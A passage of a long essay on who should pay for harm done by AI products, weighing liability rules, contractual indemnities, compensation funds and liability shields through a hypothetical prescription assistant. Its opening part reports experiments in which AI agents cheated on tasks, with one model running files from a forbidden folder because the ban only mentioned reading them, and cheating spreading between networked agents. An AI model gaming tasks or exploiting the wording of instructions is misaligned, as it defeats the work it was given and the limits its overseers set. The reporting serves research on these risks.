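| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a deployer seldom knows which shortcut an agent will find. That warning more than halved cheating by one model, but the other cheated more often with it than without it. Even under the explicit ban, another model, GLM-5.2, ran files from the folder, and its written reasoning included the point that the ban covered reading them but not running them.

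*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found weaker effects on data-analysis tasks. Telling seven agents not to use invalid shortcuts reduced cheating from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs on average, and one model, GPT-5.4, accounted for most of the improvement. Asking agents to judge the validity of their own work made almost no difference. Changing the software around the model also made almost no difference in the two cases tested.

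A deployer's decisions about how agents work together may matter more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting bad work was not enough to stop the spread, as 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. So a deployer that lets agents see each other's work can create a risk that the same model would seldom pose when working alone.

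The experiments suggest that deployers control a substantial part of the risk, but how well some of their precautions work depends on the model. An instruction that costs nothing may be enough with one model and useless with another. The experiments used computing and data tasks, and none tested a human check, so they can't show how many wrong doses a pharmacist would catch.

### Shared and shifting control

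If every party influences the result, there may be no single cheapest avoider. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) points out that a system's behaviour depends on many components, including the deployer's instructions, safety filters and document search, and that evaluations often overlook how these interact. Suppose the prescription model tends to guess when a record is incomplete, and the software firm has told it never to leave the dose blank. Either removing that instruction or training the model better might alone have stopped it from guessing.

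Calabresi's rule can still work when parties share control. Here the software firm could have prevented the error by deleting a sentence, while the developer would have had to retrain the model, so the firm is the cheapest avoider. If two precautions cost about the same and either would be enough, it matters little for prevention which party pays. The rule fails when good prevention needs precautions from both parties. If the developer had to pay for all the harm from the assistant, the firm would have little reason to hire pharmacists. Formal models of shared precaution address this problem.

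Who can prevent a harm also changes over time. Software companies now revise their products continuously, and Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, links this to the growing difficulty of assigning responsibility. A developer's update can alter a product that the deployer tested a month earlier. A better model can also make a human check unnecessary, or leave it as the only way to catch the few errors that remain. A court would have to establish who could have prevented the harm when it happened. It can do so only if the parties have kept old versions and records of their changes.

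Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po, addresses this "problem of many hands" in a report that Mozilla (2025) commissioned. As a starting point, she would have the parties share liability where a claimant can show fault, and she would give claimants better access to evidence and an easier burden of proof. She would apply strict liability in some cases. Her approach doesn't require a single cheapest avoider, but under the fault-based part, courts must again decide how much care each company should have taken, a task Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare judges.

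When nobody can identify the cheapest avoider, Calabresi would put the loss on the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. If the software firm had to pay for all $4m of harm, it could offer the developer $1m to carry out the safety training. The firm would avoid $2m of harm and come out $1m ahead, and the developer would make $400,000 after its costs. The software firm could arrange such a deal if the developer were willing to negotiate, but patients couldn't, since few of them know which model their clinic uses.

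## The case for letting contracts decide

When the party liable to the victims pays another party to prevent the harm, the law does not have to identify the best party to hold liable. The economist Ronald Coase built a general argument on this possibility in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He described a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year, and a third raises the loss to $6.

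If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for crop damage, the third steer costs him $3 a year, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than that. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he turns down. The same reasoning applies to precautions: if four steers would destroy $10 of crops and a fence costs $9, one of the neighbours will pay for the fence whoever is liable. The law affects which of them is richer, but the size of the herd is "independent of the legal position".

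Economists call this the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many inconsistent with each other. The version he defends holds that if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient result no matter who starts with the legal right. Coase considered costless bargaining a useful fiction and spent most of his article on what happens when bargaining is expensive.

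### A bargain over the prescription assistant

The developer and the software firm in the clinic example are better placed to bargain than two quarrelling neighbours, because they already have a contract and a price. Suppose again that the law makes the software firm pay for all $4m of harm. The two can write their deal for safety training as an indemnity, in which the firm pays $1m more a year for the model and the developer covers the $2m of harm that only training can prevent. Leaving the model as it is would now cost the developer $2m a year, so it carries out the training, and the firm hires pharmacists to reduce what it still owes.

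Suppose instead that the law makes the developer pay for everything. The developer will buy the training without a contract requiring it, but it needs the firm to hire pharmacists. The firm therefore agrees to indemnify the developer for mistakes that pharmacists could have caught. The developer also has to pay for the last $1m of harm, which neither precaution prevents, so it raises its fee by $2m instead of $1m.

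| | Firm liable by law | Developer liable by law |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the developer's fee | $1m | $2m |
| Developer spends on training | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Firm spends on pharmacists | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Who pays for the last $1m of harm | Firm | Developer |
| Developer's final profit | $1.4m | $1.4m |
| Firm's final profit | $0.7m | $0.7m |

Both precautions happen under either law, and the fee cancels out the difference in who pays the patients. The firm would have paid up to $2m for the first indemnity, and the developer would have accepted anything over $0.6m. The exact fee, and each side's gain, therefore depends on how well they bargain. The firm will also try to charge the clinics more, since its profit has fallen from $3m to $0.7m. If it succeeds, a cost that the law placed on the developer will reach the clinics through two prices.

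This takes time. If the law changes halfway through a five-year contract with a fixed fee, the newly liable party bears the cost until the two renegotiate.

There is good evidence that liability costs move through prices. Fishback and Kantor (1995) found in *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?* that when American states made employers compensate injured workers, employers recovered a significant part of the cost by paying some workers less. Nonunion coal miners lost as much in wages as they could expect to gain in benefits, while union miners lost much less.

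However, buyers may not want the protection they are paying for. When vaccine makers became liable for injuries, vaccine prices came to include a kind of compulsory insurance. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change had left about a million fewer American children properly immunised against polio, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Supporters of free contract would let buyers decline such insurance and pay less.

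The evidence is weaker for Coase's other prediction, that the choice of rule makes no difference to what people do. Several studies that Medema reviews found that workers' compensation laws changed how often accidents happened and how serious they were. Crop production also rose significantly in nineteenth-century California after the state made ranchers responsible for the damage their cattle did. If farmers and ranchers had already bargained their way to the best result, the new law should have changed only who paid.

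### Why a seller would offer an indemnity

In the example, the developer offers an indemnity because the firm pays for it. The developer can also have reasons to offer one that don't depend on who is legally liable.

An indemnity can show that a product is good. Suppose an indemnity would cost one developer $0.2m a year in claims and a rival with a worse model $2m. If buyers will pay $1m more a year for a model that comes with an indemnity, the first developer would gain $0.8m a year by offering one, and the rival would lose $1m. A buyer who can't test either model can therefore learn something about their quality from which developer offers an indemnity.

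In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that generative AI makes this kind of signal more important. An impressive technical document used to be some evidence of competence, because bad suppliers found it harder to produce one. Now anyone can generate one for almost nothing, but a promise to pay when something goes wrong still costs a bad supplier more than a good one. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has some interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

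An indemnity also reassures a buyer about what the seller will do later. Without an indemnity, the developer could take its extra $1m and then skip the training to save $0.6m, and the software firm might not find out for years. With one, skipping the training would still save the developer $0.6m but would cost it $2m.

Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI software. A mathematical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt the product and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. OpenAI and Anthropic offered copyright indemnities to customers soon afterwards, according to the law firm Proskauer. When every large supplier offers an indemnity, it no longer helps a buyer choose between them, though each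 supplier still has a reason to avoid claims. An indemnity's effect also depends heavily on the exclusions and caps in the contract.

A very generous indemnity can backfire. De Chiara and colleagues point out that when the developer is liable, a professional may use an AI system partly because someone else will pay if it is wrong, and may then check its answers less carefully. The indemnity in the clinic example therefore covers only the mistakes that training can prevent, and the software firm still pays for the ones its pharmacists should have caught. But the two companies then need a way to tell these mistakes apart, and they may still end up in court.

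### When bargaining works

Coase recognized that real bargains cost money. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, so they will bargain only if the gain exceeds these costs. A deal that leads to the safety training is worth $1.4m a year after paying for the training, which would easily cover a lawyer's bill. A software firm with one-thousandth of the business would have only $1,400 a year at stake and would probably sign whatever contract the developer sent.

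Negotiation is also difficult when a developer has thousands of customers, because safer training benefits all of them and each would like the others to pay for it. The developer can solve this problem by offering everyone the same indemnity at a higher price, but then customers are buying on standard terms that nobody negotiated.

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, observe that AI companies can shift legal risks onto users through online terms that users seldom read or understand. Customers who haven't read the terms won't pay more for better ones, so the seller has no reason to improve them. Market power doesn't by itself explain the problem, because a powerful seller should still want to offer good terms if its customers will pay for them, and it can use its power to charge a higher price.

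Customers also need to know roughly how safe the product is, or they can't tell what an indemnity is worth. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* treats the differences that arise over a product's life between what producers and consumers know as one of the main ways real markets depart from the ideal. A developer may discover a dangerous flaw months after signing the contract. It may also invest less in accuracy than its customers think, if they can't observe what it does. An indemnity is also worth nothing if the company that promised it can't pay.

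Experiments on how well people bargain have had mixed results. In one that Medema describes, people negotiated over whether one of them would hold a foul-tasting liquid in their mouth for 20 seconds, and they reached the efficient result in 38 of 40 trials. In other experiments, bargaining failed more often when one side had private information. The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth asked the lawyers in 20 nuisance lawsuits between neighbours what happened after the judgment. Nobody had tried to bargain after the judgment in any of the cases. The lawyers blamed bad feeling between the parties and a reluctance to trade such rights for cash.

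I expect a developer and a software firm to bargain more successfully than Farnsworth's neighbours did, because they are used to trading things for cash and usually want to keep doing business.

 But the developer often has private information about its model's faults, which is the condition under which bargaining went badly in the laboratory.

### People outside the contract

If markets worked well enough, courts would only have to enforce whatever division of product risk the contracts set out, according to an encyclopedia article on FindLaw. That conclusion covers buyers but not the clinics' patients, who never agreed to anything with the developer or the software firm.

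In theory the patients could bargain too. Suppose the assistant handles prescriptions for 400,000 people and the law gives them no claim when the assistant harms them. Both precautions together would cost each patient $2.25 a year and spare each an average of $7.50 of harm. But someone would have to organise 400,000 people, and any of them could refuse to contribute and hope the others paid. Many people would also think it wrong for patients to pay a company not to injure them, and the Coase theorem doesn't address that objection because it concerns efficiency.

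The main objection to relying on contracts, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, is that contract allocates loss between deployer and provider "but not to the person harmed". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that when a contract doesn't deal with harm to strangers, they have to rely on the common law, which may not help them. Without a law that protects patients, the developer and the software firm could agree on a contract that suits them both and leaves patients to bear all $4m of the harm.

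But the law can guarantee the victim's compensation and still let companies decide who bears the cost, as the EU's product liability directive already does when the supplier is a small software company. Once somebody in the chain has to pay the patients in full, the companies can negotiate how to split the whole $4m.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, worked out when this is enough. In their mathematical model, competing manufacturers sell a product that can injure third parties, and both safer design and more careful use can reduce the harm. If users can pay for all the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety, making users alone liable gives the best result. Users take care, pay extra for a safer product because it saves them money later, and don't buy too much of it.

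The result changes if users can't pay. Suppose a clinic has a 1% chance each year of causing $5m of harm but has only $2m. The expected harm is $50,000, of which the clinic expects to pay $20,000, so it will refuse a safety feature that costs $30,000 and removes the whole risk. Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much as it can and the manufacturer cover the shortfall. The manufacturer then has to add $30,000 to the price of the version without the feature to cover its own expected payments. With the clinic's own expected payments included, that version costs it an extra $50,000, while the safer one costs an extra $30,000, so it buys the safer one. The clinic itself is still less careful than it should be, because it can't lose more than $2m.

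Making the manufacturer cover the shortfall can drive out harmless users when some users are much more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 users, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If none of them can pay for harm, the manufacturer has to charge $13 to cover production and the average harm per user. The harmless users stop buying, so the price rises to $310, which only the dangerous user will pay.

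A general-purpose AI model could have the same problem, since most of its users never hurt anybody. But the example assumes that the manufacturer can't tell the users apart. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can often see what a customer is doing with it, and can charge more for medical use or refuse to allow it.

Hay and Spier also assume a single manufacturer, but ask where responsibility should stop when there are several. The bomber who destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, each from a different company. In an AI chain, either the software firm or the developer could be made to cover the shortfall. If both can pay and can bargain easily, Coase's argument implies that either choice will lead to the same precautions. Otherwise, the choice matters and must again take into account who can prevent the harm.

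Some legislators don't want contracts to decide even how companies divide liability among themselves. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies from January 2027 to automated decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It voids any contract term that would indemnify a developer or deployer for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Companies may still buy insurance, and most of their other commercial terms stand. The ban prevents some useful bargains, since a deployer might gladly take on a risk it can manage cheaply in return for a lower fee. The ban makes more sense when a small deployer has signed standard terms without being able to judge the risk, because the developer would otherwise have less reason to test its system for bias.

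## The case for the public carrying part of the cost

Contracts can move the cost of harm between companies and their customers, but an AI product may benefit people outside the contract as well as harm them. A fourth answer to who should pay is that the public should carry part of the cost because it receives part of the benefit.

Long before AI, judges disagreed about whether the public should bear part of the cost of useful but dangerous machines. In 1873 New York's highest court refused to make the owner of an exploded steam boiler pay for a neighbour's damage without proof of carelessness. The court reasoned that civilisation needed factories and railways, and that the neighbour was compensated by "the general good, in which he shares" (quoted in Hylton, 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*). An English court took the opposite view in 1880, after sparks from a traction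 engine burned a haystack. It said that if the owner couldn't pay for the damage out of the machine's earnings, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

The English view would be right if the owner collected everything the machine was worth. Often the owner collects only part of it.

### Private gain and outside benefit

A firm that has to pay for all the harm its AI system causes will deploy the system only if its own gain is larger than the harm. Society is better off whenever the firm's gain plus the benefit to people who don't pay the firm is larger than the harm. When the harm is larger than the firm's gain but smaller than the total gain, the firm won't deploy a system that would leave society better off.

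Suppose a product would earn the firm $1m (G), bring the public $3m of benefit (B) and cause $2m of harm (H). If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1m by launching, so it wouldn't launch, even though launching would leave everyone together $2m better off. If the public paid for slightly more than half of the harm, the firm would launch, and the public would get $3m of benefit for a little over $1m.

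The size of B matters. If B were only 0.5, the launch would do $0.5m more harm than good, but a firm that paid for none of the harm would still launch.

Who receives the benefit also matters. In the clinic example, the software firm earns $3m, so it would lose $1m a year if it had to pay for all $4m of harm. But the clinics have a surplus of $6m, and the firm could charge them more. A seller in this position is left with a loss only when it can't collect enough of its users' gains, for example because it has to charge every clinic the same price and some would leave if the price rose. Outsiders' gains are harder to collect. A developer that publishes its model for free can't bill everyone who benefits from the research that others do with it.

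Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, raised a similar doubt about medicine. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat had suggested that some doctors should pay lower damages because patients gain more than they pay for. Hylton replied that most patients know this, and that he had seen no evidence that demand for medical care failed to reflect it. He added that the same argument would apply to food.

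Legal scholars disagree about how much AI benefits third parties. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, argues that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits while third parties bear most of the risk (Weil, 2024, *The limits of liability*). Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects large benefits to third parties because the models are as general-purpose as computers or the internet. Economists' estimates of how much value innovators keep are relevant, but even if sellers keep little, the rest may go to customers rather than third parties.

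### Hylton's theory of strict liability

Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) argues that whether courts apply strict liability or negligence to an activity depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other and on how much of the activity's benefit goes to outsiders. In his view, strict liability suits activities that create much more risk than benefit for others, while negligence suits those where the two roughly balance.

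If B equals H, they cancel out in the inequality, and society wants the firm to go ahead whenever G is above zero. A careful firm under negligence makes the same choice because it ignores both the benefit and the remaining harm to others. If B is zero, society wants the firm to go ahead only when G > H, which is also the firm's test under strict liability.

| Activity | Risk and benefit to others | Rule |
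|---|---|---|
| Blasting | Much more risk than benefit | Strict liability |
| Driving | Drivers impose similar risks on each other | Negligence |
| Supplying water | Serious risk but large benefit | Negligence |
| Rescuing people | More benefit than risk | A rescuer who gets hurt can still claim, unless reckless |
| Keeping a dangerous animal | Risk with little benefit | Strict liability |
| Running a zoo or wildlife park | Similar risk with more benefit | Sometimes negligence |

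Hylton counts some unexpected benefits, such as the small protection from robbers that each driver gives others by making the road busier. His theory also explains why the same activity can fall under different rules in different places. If everyone in a district used the same amount of dynamite, they would all impose the same risk on each other, and strict liability would be unnecessary.

The theory fits these cases well, but some of them have other explanations. William Landes and Richard Posner explained strict liability for dangerous animals by the difficulty of controlling them, which makes it better to move the animal than to guard it. Even where the theory describes what courts have done, it doesn't prove that they judged the benefits correctly.

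Applying strict liability to AI requires deciding what the activity is. Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?* and favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks a general strict-liability rule would be far too broad for a model with thousands of uses. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to compensate the victim under such a rule, even though the same lessons help many honest students. He defends negligence as the main rule but rejects the view that developers should owe nothing when people misuse their models.

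### Safe harbours, caps and compensation funds

Legislators can relieve a firm of some of the cost of harm in several ways. They can create a safe harbour, which protects the firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing a safety test. They can cap what the firm pays, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents since 1957. They can also set up a compensation fund, which pays victims with money the government collects through a tax or levy.

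Of these, only the fund pays victims. A safe harbour or a cap leaves the unpaid part of the harm with the injured person unless somebody else covers it. In the clinic example, a safe harbour would leave the last $1m of harm with the roughly 100 patients who suffer it, while a fund could spread it over all 400,000 patients at $2.50 a year each.

### The US vaccine injury programme

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program combines a compensation fund with legal protection for manufacturers. In the 1980s, lawsuits raised the price of childhood vaccines and drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress created the program in 1986 to keep vaccines available and compensate the few people they injure.

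Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the federal health department, not the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury if it is listed in an official table and appeared within a set time. Otherwise, the person has to prove the cause. According to HRSA (2025), the agency that runs the compensation programme, it covers medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees. It caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and pays $250,000 for a death, but it doesn't cap the total award.

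The money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease that the vaccine prevents. The tax is $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. Manufacturers add the tax to the price, so the person getting the vaccine, their insurer or a public health scheme pays it. The people who benefit therefore cover the cost, except for those protected only by their neighbours' vaccinations, who pay nothing.

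From mid-June 2024 to the end of November 2025, people filed 1,869 petitions and the programme decided 1,713 (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). It compensated 1,452 of those it decided, or about 85%. The health department conceded 592 of the compensated cases. Most of the other 860 ended in settlements, so a payment doesn't always mean that the vaccine caused the injury.

A person can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the 1986 law protects the company against most claims. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue on the ground that a safer design was possible. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits this protection with reviving the vaccine market. Research grew, several new vaccines were approved and prices partly stabilised.

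One weakness of the arrangement as a model for AI is that the tax gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines, since it is the same whether a vaccine injures one person in a million or ten. Regulators have to push for safety instead, by testing vaccines before sale and watching for injuries afterwards. American AI developers face no comparable approval process, though a draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

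Officials also need to know which injuries a fund should cover. They could list the ones that an assistant for drafting prescriptions is likely to cause, and tax each renewal it drafts. They would struggle to write such a list for a general-purpose model, whose victims might include a poisoned patient, a defamed professor and someone who lost their cryptocurrency.

### AI liability shields

In June 2025 U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*. It would protect AI developers from liability for a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, test results, limits and safeguards, and the specification contains the instructions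 that shape the model's behaviour. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known failures and suitable uses.

The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused a later injury, it would lose the protection. The bill would override state law.

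The bill defines a developer to include any company that markets an AI product under its own name. In the clinic example, it would therefore protect both the model developer and the software firm. A doctor who carelessly approved a wrong dose would have to pay the patient. If the doctor had taken reasonable care and still missed the error, the patient would probably get nothing, since the bill sets up no compensation fund.

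Lummis denies that this is blanket immunity. Her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), says professionals would still have to check the system's output, with help from the disclosures, and stand behind their advice. But the outside-benefit argument applies poorly to the bill, because professionals pay for their tools and can pass the cost on to clients. It applies better to a freely published model, which earns its developer little and may benefit many strangers.

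The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

State bills have taken different approaches:

- **Illinois SB 3444**, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect the developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms". According to Quartz (2026), these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic backed a rival that would make developers liable for certain harms to children, and experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.
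- **California SB 813** would have given companies some protection if an independent organisation certified that they met a heightened standard of care. It stalled in 2025. Fathom, the group behind it, planned a revised version for 2026 with a different form of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).
- **Virginia HB 797**, which became law in 2026, only orders a study of such independent organisations, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains.

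SB 3444 went to a committee in February 2026 and was not among the enacted laws that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed that August. Illinois did enact another bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). In Congress, an October 2026 bill would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

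Under the Illinois threshold, a developer that carelessly caused 99 deaths could have owed the families full damages, while one that carelessly caused 100 could have owed nothing.

### Subsidies instead of shields

Weil accepts that some AI development benefits outsiders. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes rewarding such development directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, while developers stay liable for the harm they cause. Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), likewise prefers strict liability combined with subsidies over a negligence rule.

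Their reason is that a shield makes the firm more willing to launch the product but less willing to spend money on making it safe. Suppose the firm from the first example can buy a precaution for $0.5m that cuts the harm from $2m to $1m. The table shows what the firm would end up with under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | The firm's choice |
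|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm | −1 | −0.5 | No launch |
| Firm pays for 45% of harm | 0.1 | 0.05 | Launch without precaution |
| Full shield | 1 | 0.5 | Launch without precaution |
| Firm pays for all harm and gets a $2m subsidy | 1 | 1.5 | Launch with precaution |
| Negligence | −1 | 0.5 | Launch with precaution |

Launching with the precaution is best for society. The subsidy achieves this because the firm still saves $1m in damages by spending $0.5m. Reducing damages to 45% gets the product launched but makes the precaution unprofitable. Hylton raised a similar objection in 2006, that lower damages for doctors might weaken their reason to take care. He preferred that courts examine more carefully what caused the injury.

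In the table, a negligence rule does as well as the subsidy and costs taxpayers nothing, but victims still bear the remaining $1m of harm. The rule also depends on the court recognising that the firm should have bought the precaution.

Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work for AI. Governments would have to estimate how much a technology with an enormous range of uses benefits outsiders, and he thinks that estimate would be difficult even for cars. A general subsidy also wouldn't change how a model answers individual questions. Suppose each answer about safe and unsafe doses of a medicine earns the developer 1 cent, gives outsiders 3 cents of benefit and causes 2 cents of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would train the model to refuse. A $10m grant wouldn't change that, because the developer would keep the grant whether or not the model answered. The government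 would have to pay for each answer instead, and it would need to know which answers were useful.

This is a good objection to relying on grants, but it supports a negligence rule more than a liability shield. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified, so it still has a reason to avoid giving dangerous answers.

Supporters of liability shields reply that courts make mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and that AI companies might then be unable to get insurance. The richest companies could cover their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has similarly argued for a pause on state AI rules on the grounds that a patchwork of liability laws would hurt smaller developers (Weil, 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). Hyperdimensional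 cites historical precedents: COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media all had some protection from liability.

The historical argument is weak on its own, because cars and aeroplanes spread widely even though their makers faced lawsuits. Vaccines and rocket launches also need government approval, so regulators provide some of the pressure that liability otherwise would.

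The argument that courts make mistakes is stronger, and it supports a safe harbour that depends on specific precautions. If the firm in the table could get protection only by buying the $0.5m precaution, it would do so and launch, without having to guess what a jury might later think. California's certification plan comes closer to this than the RISE Act, whose conditions mostly concern documents. Under the RISE Act, a developer could publish an honest account of a badly tested model and still qualify for protection, unless its conduct was reckless.

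Once certified, a developer has little reason to adopt a better precaution discovered a month later, so the certifier would have to keep raising the standard. Victims would still bear the last $1m of harm unless a fund paid them, perhaps from a levy on each use of the product.

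## Who actually captures the gains

Nobody knows how much AI products benefit outsiders, but many companies in the chain report their profits every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, suppliers of chips and computing power made the biggest profits, and they have little control over what an AI product does.

The figures below come from NVIDIA; two Xinhua reports, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) and *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026); and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and investment gains or losses.

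| Company | Main business | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | $67 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $46.0bn | $17.8bn | $39 |
| Google Cloud | Cloud computing and AI models | $30.7bn | $11.1bn | $36 |
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$3 |

Some of this money comes from outside AI. Amazon's cloud business also stores files and runs ordinary websites. Data-centre products brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and most of those products are now used for AI. Google designs chips, trains models and sells access to both, so its figures cover several positions in the chain.

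The revenues also overlap. A software firm uses part of what its customers pay to buy services from Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon buys chips from Nvidia, so part of the same dollar appears in four companies' revenue. Adding up the column would therefore overstate what customers spend.

A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it will be in use. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4bn more cash than it took in over the 12 months to September, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had record capital spending of $51.4bn in the third quarter and a cash shortfall of $9.1bn. If demand for AI disappoints, these companies will have to write off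 some of those data centres, and today's profits will turn out to have been overstated.

### Four answers for one developer

Anthropic's gains look very different depending on the measure. Its revenue rose from $1.4bn to $17bn in a year, but it had an operating loss of $567m. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Without $2bn in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

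Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. On that measure, its profit was about $2.6bn, or 15% of revenue.

Its net loss, by contrast, was $23.3bn. Most of this came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it may have to hand over, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the same effect explains most of the $80bn that Anthropic lost on paper in the first half of 2026. Anthropic brought in $3.45bn more cash than it spent in those six months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put its expected stock-market value at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

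Anthropic reported enormous losses largely because investors thought it was worth more. A rule based on net income would have charged it less as its owners became richer. Under a rule based on operating profit, its liability would have depended on the date, because it had an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and a loss in the third. A patient could have collected from it for a wrong dose received in June, but not for the same dose received in September.

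OpenAI's loss in 2025 was much larger. It had revenue of $13.07bn and an operating loss of $20.92bn, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

Other companies gain by owning part of a developer. Amazon recorded $9.5bn of pretax gains on its Anthropic investment in the third quarter of 2025. Such gains can reverse quickly. Alphabet gained $10.73bn on its shareholdings in that quarter and lost $8.66bn on them a year later. If liability were based on these figures, a fall in share prices would reduce what an investor owed people a product had already injured.

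### What each company passes on

Developers pass a large part of their revenue to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic spent $5.6bn on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its revenue. In late 2025, it spent more on computing than it earned. It has committed to about $895bn of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

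OpenAI passed on even more. Its payments to Microsoft made up nearly half of its $34bn of costs in 2025 and exceeded its entire revenue. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains both as a supplier and as an investor.

Few deployers publish comparable accounts. The best evidence is on gross margin, the part of revenue that remains after the direct cost of providing a service. *The State of AI 2025*, by the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, reports gross margins of about 25% at the fastest-growing AI start-ups and about 60% at a steadier-growing group. The first group therefore spent about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue on providing the service, and the second about 40 cents. Those amounts are upper limits on what went to model developers, because they also include hosting and customer support. The sample consists of successful start-ups, so it is weak evidence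 about a bank or hospital that builds a chatbot for its own use.

The split of gains between developers and their customers can also change quickly. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. Lower prices may also have attracted more business, so Anthropic would not necessarily have broken even without them. But the lower prices moved a substantial gain to deployers and users in three months.

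### What users gain

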